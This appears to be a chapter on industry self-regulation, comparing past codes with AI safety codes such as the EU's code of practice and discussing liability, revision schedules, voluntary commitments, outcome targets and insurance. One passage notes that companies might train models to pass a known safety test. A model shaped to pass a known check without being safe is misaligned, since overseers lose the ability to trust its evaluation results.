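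In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed some common features of effective self-regulation: pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum for writing new rules. The table applies this list to some of the codes from earlier chapters.

| Code | Outside pressure | Who checked | How the text changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
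| Responsible Care before 2005 | Public opinion and possible regulation | Mostly members themselves | Major overhaul in 2002 | Fewer accidents, no faster cuts in pollution |
| Carmakers' braking pledge | Possible federal rule | Carmakers reported their own figures | It didn't | Floor rose, then froze |
| US infant product standards | Federal law | Federal regulator | Automatically, unless the regulator objects | Floor rose, with some serious mistakes |
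| Takeover Code | Loss of access to the market | Takeover Panel | The Panel amends it | Stayed current |
| LIBOR rules before 2013 | Very little | Nobody effectively | The banks' association could change them | Widespread false answers |

The braking pledge succeeded without impartial checks, probably because it is easy to see whether a car has automatic brakes. It is much harder to see whether a bank is estimating its borrowing costs honestly, or how good an AI developer's safety testing is. Outside checks therefore matter more for an AI code than they did for the pledge.

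Broad coverage also helped, because careful firms had less reason to fear that rivals would undercut them. The carmakers that made the pledge held nearly the whole market, and the Takeover Code applied to everyone involved in a bid.

### When following the code is a defence

A firm's reasons for exceeding a code also depend on what happens when someone sues. Suppose Larkfield has completed the four weeks of outside testing that its code requires. Another four weeks would cost $1 million and cut the chance of an accident causing $100 million of damage from 3% to 1%. That would prevent $2 million of expected damage, so society would gain from the extra testing.

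If following the code is a complete defence, Larkfield owes the victims nothing once it has tested for four weeks. Extra testing would cost it $1 million without reducing its liability.

If following the code is only evidence of care, a court can still decide that a careful developer would have tested for longer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a court decides this if Larkfield tests for four weeks, and no chance if it tests for eight. Larkfield's expected damages after four weeks are half of 3% of $100 million, or $1.5 million, so it saves money by testing for eight. But if courts usually defer to the code and the chance is only 20%, its expected damages are $600,000 and it stops at four weeks. Compliance can therefore work almost like a complete defence if judges give it enough weight as evidence.

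American courts have long been reluctant to let an industry decide what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to hear the forecast. Tugs didn't generally carry radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the tugs' owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

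Treating compliance only as evidence also makes practical sense, because drafters write for typical cases and a firm may know about a danger in its own product that the code ignores. The US Congress has taken a similar view of government standards. Under its statutes on consumer products and car safety, a firm that meets a federal standard can still be liable under common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The case for exempting a firm from liability is weaker when the code it followed was written by its own industry.

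The argument for making compliance with a code a complete defence is that it gives firms a strong reason to adopt the code and protects careful firms from being judged in hindsight. The defence may therefore bring careless firms up to the code's standard, but it also removes a reason for the best firms to exceed it.

Liability protection can also attract the wrong members. King and Lenox noted that a firm accused of causing environmental damage could point to Responsible Care as proof that it followed accepted practice. This may be one reason firms in dirtier branches of the industry joined. Lenox adds that the standard of care may decline if courts judge firms by common practice and members gradually cut back on precautions.

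### Keeping a code up to date

One remedy for freezing is to require the best practice available at the time, so that the standard can rise without an amendment. The EU's AI code does this by having developers of the most capable models commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. If researchers publish a much better test of a model's hacking ability, a signatory will find it hard to defend an old test by saying that everyone used it in 2025.

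The drawback is that somebody has to decide what the state of the art is. Developers know the most about their own methods, and a technique that none of them adopts may never count as state of the art. Even the best current practice may fall well short of what safety requires. SaferAI's researchers graded twelve safety frameworks, and a company that combined the best practices from all of them would still have scored about half marks.

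Another provision in the EU code can lower the standard automatically. Signatories don't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. But each powerful open model a company publishes can release other developers from their security commitments, however dangerous their models are.

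The EU code is also due for review at least every two years. Its first version took about ten months to draft. If a new version appears every two years and takes as long to write, the text will be about 22 months out of date on average. If drafting starts only when the two years are up, the average rises to 27 months. These figures are slightly too high, because drafters can add new findings as they go. A review can also end without any changes to the text.

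Drafters could save time by revising the code one part at a time. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk, so that updating one wouldn't delay the others. The final code's separate chapters would make this fairly easy. If the safety chapter were replaced every year, the version in force would be about 16 months out of date on average, even if each one still took ten months to write.

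An expiry date puts more pressure on everyone to finish revising a code than a review date does. When a review is late, the old text stays in force, which suits firms that are comfortable with it. If the old text expires instead, those firms have a reason to help complete the new one. Britain's financial regulator does a version of this by recognising the currency-trading code for about three years at a time. But a deadline risks a hurried renewal of the same text, or a gap with no code.

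The EU's AI code has no expiry date. A gap would matter less in the EU, where the AI Act's duties would still apply, than in the United States, which has no equivalent federal law to back the White House accord.

### Giving firms a reason to do more

A rebuttable presumption gives a firm credit for following a code but lets an opponent overturn that credit with evidence. Its effect depends on what evidence is enough to overturn it. If a claimant can succeed only by proving that the firm broke the code, the presumption is nearly a complete defence. A firm has more reason to look beyond the code if a claimant can also succeed by showing that a better precaution was available at reasonable cost. Legislators could also end the presumption for any version of a code that is more than, say, two years old.

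The EU's AI code gives even less protection. Under the code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, which should discourage careful developers from cutting back. But the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. If it rarely checks anything else, developers will learn that following the code is enough.

Firms also need a way to promise more than the minimum without adding to their legal risk. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that the Commission could promise not to enforce voluntary extras, protect firms that try in good faith to keep them, or divide the code into core requirements and aspirations. Anthropic similarly keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with California's law.

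The public can rely less on a promise nobody can enforce, and voluntary practice can change quickly. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

A reasonable compromise would let a firm withdraw an extra promise with three months' public notice but penalise it for hiding a breach. Larkfield could then promise eight weeks of testing without much legal risk, and outsiders would know about any withdrawal before it took effect. This wouldn't work for a promise to pause development in an emergency, since a company could give notice as soon as an emergency looked likely.

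### Testing results as well as paperwork

Responsible Care's experience suggests that a code should set targets for results where it can. The braking pledge specified how much a car had to slow down in a test, which left little room for argument about whether a system passed. But a target for results can freeze as easily as any other requirement. The braking test never went above 25 mph, although most serious crashes happen at higher speeds.

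An AI code could require, for example, that outside experts with a week's access to a model fail to get working instructions for a biological weapon. The EU code instead lets each company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. A common target would be hard to set while testing methods are immature, and companies might train their models to pass a test they knew about.

Waiting to count actual disasters wouldn't work either. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, ten years would still pass without one about 90% of the time.

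Test results also depend on judgements that are easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused dangerous requests when OpenAI tested its abilities. Martino Lena explains that OpenAI counted these refusals as successes to avoid underestimating what the model could do. Another developer might count them as failures and report that a similar model was less dangerous. Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the EU code include a public list of the points where developers make such choices. Companies would have to explain each choice, and the AI Office could compare their explanations. The list would make it easier to agree on a common target later, though it wouldn't set one itself.

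Audits need to cover results too, and auditors need to report to someone who can act on their findings. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had few companies and limited competition. AI has few leading companies but fierce competition, so rivals are less likely to discipline one another. The EU's AI Office can now restrict access to a model, so outside evaluators in Europe have a regulator that can act on what they report.

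Insurers could do some of the checking, because they lose money when a customer causes harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers in other industries have enforced safety codes and audited how companies manage risk, but that some have also encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. Trout, who is affiliated with an AI insurance company, argues that frontier developers should have to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. He doubts that this will happen without a legal requirement, because a company that can't lose more than it owns has little reason to insure against damage far beyond that amount.
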